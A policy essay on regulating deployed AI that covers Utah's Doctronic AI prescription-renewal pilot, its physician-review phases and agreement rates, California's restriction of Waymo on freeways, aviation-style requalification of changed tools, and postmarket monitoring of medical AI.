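Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend state rules for one company and one product for a limited time. In January 2026 Doctronic, a health technology company, began using AI there to renew prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) covers 192 medicines. The AI may not issue new prescriptions, change doses or renew controlled substances. It asks patients about side effects, allergies and other medicines,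 and refers complicated cases to a physician. The original agreement set out three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Doctronic's proposal cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its AI matched the clinician's main diagnosis in 81% of cases and treatment plan in 99.2%. The study is some evidence of medical skill, but diagnosing a new illness is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood pressure drug. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), which summarises a critique in JAMA Health Forum, calls the pre-launch evidence limited. It also points out that an expiring prescription gives doctors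 a reason to see a patient and check for other problems.

The agreement required Doctronic to measure how often physicians agreed with its AI, but set no minimum rate. Under a later agreement with Legion Health, covering psychiatric medicines, physicians must agree with the AI in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Legion would meet the first threshold with four disagreements in 250 requests, but the true rate of disagreement could still be nearly 4%.

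Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second physician reviewed the case when the first wanted more information. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases, which, like the 91% figure, is below Legion's 98% threshold.

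The way the 97% was measured also favored the AI. Only cases in which the first physician had doubts went to a second one, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. The physicians worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new medicine, a physician might approve a renewal without knowing it was dangerous. The state has since started an independent review.

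The AI referred the other 28% of cases to physicians, who considered 31% of those referrals too cautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That may well help patients, but the existing results come from the more cautious version. The agreement's phases are based on the number of patients, not the software version, so an update doesn't automatically restart the count. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar, warned of this kind of "scope creep", in which vendors change a product after a customer has accepted it and face less scrutiny than at the start.

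In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot, which they had learned about only after the agreement took effect. The Utah Department of Commerce refused because a physician still reviewed every renewal before it reached a pharmacy (*DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That is a good answer for phase one but not for the later phases, which worried doctors most. The American College of Physicians also objected to letting AI approve renewals without a physician reviewing them at the time.

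After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But outside testers had found weaknesses that people could deliberately exploit, and the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. In July, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon, but after seven months the pilot was still in phase one.

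The state later made the conditions stricter. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that each group of medicines now needs its own 250 prescriptions and the office's approval before it can advance, so a good record on allergy tablets doesn't count towards heart medicines. The office also removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, from the list. A company that misses a benchmark in one of the state's pilots can't advance, no matter how long it has waited. Doctronic's initial term ran to October 2026, and the office has to decide on any extension.

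In phase three, the sample might be too small to find a problem quickly. If physicians check 5% of renewals, they will have checked only 390 after 7,800 renewals. If the share of wrong renewals had doubled from 2% to 4%, about 156 extra patients would have received a wrong renewal by then. Checking 10% would halve the number of extra patients affected before physicians had checked 390 cases. In Utah's newer pilots, where AI also diagnoses conditions such as acne, companies must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours and return to full physician review. This rule protects patients after an obvious failure, but a gradual rise in errors might not trigger it.

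### Waymo on the freeway

Regulators can also withdraw part of an approval. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Fortune reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) that several cars had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and no cars collided. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year, but kept operating on city streets.

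The restriction doesn't contradict Waymo's good crash record, because that record doesn't cover freeways, where a mistake at high speed could be much worse. California could restrict driving on one kind of road, so it didn't have to choose between ignoring the problem and removing every car.

The state acted before anyone was injured, which it could not have done if it had counted only crashes. But the cars had already made the mistake around other drivers, so the lack of injuries may have been partly luck.

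Waymo has also issued two safety recalls, and one had no fix yet when Carscoops reported them in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). A company can often repair a whole fleet with a software update, which is much faster than replacing brakes in a workshop. But until it has a safe update, it can reduce the risk only by limiting how the cars operate. The update also changes the system, so it needs its own tests.

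### Whether approval should lapse by default

In most AI regulation, an approval stands until it expires or someone finds a reason to question it. Aviation has a stricter default for the software tools that engineers use to develop and check aircraft software. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, describes how the standard DO-330 treats a tool that engineers want to use again:

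- If nothing has changed, the approval stands.
- If only the tool's surroundings have changed, the applicant has to show that the new ones are equivalent. Otherwise the approval lapses.
- If the tool has changed, the applicant analyses the effects and requalifies the parts that the change affects.

Whether a change matters depends on whether it affects the link between the tool's output and the safety goals, not on its size. For the triage tool, this rule would cover the hospital's new cameras, which the AI Act's test of substantial modification probably misses. Someone would have to show that the tool works with the new cameras before the hospital relied on them.

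Zietsman calls the comparison an analogy and applies it to the written instructions that govern AI systems, because an AI system can give different outputs for the same input. Applying the aviation default to the systems themselves would be expensive. Suppose the triage tool's provider releases 12 updates a year, and one of them doubles the number of missed melanomas. Testing every update for €20,000 would cost €240,000 a year. If the hospital noticed the bad update in about four months, the tool would miss about 7 extra melanomas. At €20,000 for each delayed diagnosis, as before, that is €140,000 of harm, less than the cost of the tests. If the hospital took 16 months to notice, the harm from 27 extra missed melanomas would be €540,000, and testing every update would be worth it.

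Delaying an update can also cause harm. If an update repairs a dangerous fault but the approval lapses until testing is finished, a hospital has to keep using the faulty version or stop using the system. A regulator could allow urgent repairs at once and require the evidence shortly afterwards, but it would have to prevent providers from calling every update urgent.

### Moving effort from review to monitoring

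In *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, a paper from the American think tank Paragon Health Institute, Coleman and Pencina (2025) argue for putting new effort into monitoring devices after release rather than lengthening the review beforehand. They consider the FDA's existing review necessary but not sufficient, because some failures appear only after months of use. More testing before release would delay useful devices and might still miss those failures. The FDA also lacks the resources to monitor many more devices by itself.

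They would therefore concentrate on devices that have unpredictable outputs and could seriously harm patients. For some devices, manufacturers would repeat their original tests at intervals that grow longer if the results stay stable. For others, hospitals would collect errors and warning signs from patient records. Hospitals with the same device would share summary data in a registry to get larger samples. If ten hospitals each see 10 melanoma patients with dark skin a year, together they could collect 69 cases in about eight months, instead of the seven years one hospital would need alone.

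Repeating the original tests is cheap and would show if an update had made the device worse. But because the test photographs would be the same, it would miss changes in the patients. Detecting those would require tests with a hospital's own data, which Coleman and Pencina also allow.

The main objection to relying on monitoring is that it detects harm only after some has occurred. That may be acceptable for a tool that schedules routine appointments, if staff can correct its mistakes within a day. It is much harder to accept for a tool that checks for melanoma, because a cancer it misses may spread before anyone finds the error. Li and colleagues add that harm from biased medical AI may be visible only across a whole population, possibly decades after release. Extra review before release is therefore most valuable for harms that are irreversible or slow to appear, although a short trial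 is likely to miss those same harms.

Monitoring also depends on people who may have little reason to do it well. Carpenter and Ezell noted that drug companies often failed to finish the studies they had promised in return for approval. Coleman and Pencina's registry would be voluntary. They expect manufacturers to join because undetected failures could lead to lawsuits and damage the manufacturers' reputations, but a manufacturer that suspects its device is getting worse might prefer not to have the data.
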